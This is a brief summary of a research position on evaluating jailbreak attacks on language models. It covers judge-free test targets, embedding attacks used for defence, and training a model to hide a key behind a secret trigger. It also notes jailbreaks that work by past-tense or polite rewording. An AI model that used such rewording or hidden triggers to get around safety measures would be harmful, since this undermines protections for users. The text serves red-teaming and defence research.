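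Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues argue that realism should not always decide the choice of test. A typical experiment combines a varied set of harmful requests, an attack that optimises a stand-in goal, and a language model as judge. Each part adds errors, and changing any part can alter the result. They suggest that some research study narrower problems with clear answers, such as whether an attack can make a model use a slur, which a program can detect without a judge. Researchers could also compare attacks by how much they raise the probability of a fixed target.

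They see attacks on a model's internal vectors mainly as a tool for developing defences. They also propose training a model to hide a key unless the input contains a secret trigger. Like the puzzles Carlini and colleagues built for GPT-2, this test would have a known solution. Researchers could run the same test with an embedding attack that doesn't use the key, much as in an unlearning audit.

They also acknowledge that success on a simple problem may not carry over to real attacks, which is the main objection to their proposal. Image classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes still failed when someone altered the colours. People have got chatbots to comply with harmful requests by putting them in the past tense or wording them more politely, methods that automatic attacks had not discovered. Real services also add filters around the model, which a test of the model alone leaves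 out.

One of their predictions has already failed. They expected few independent teams to retest published defences, because attacks on language models take so much computing time and human effort. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues published their retest of 12 defences.
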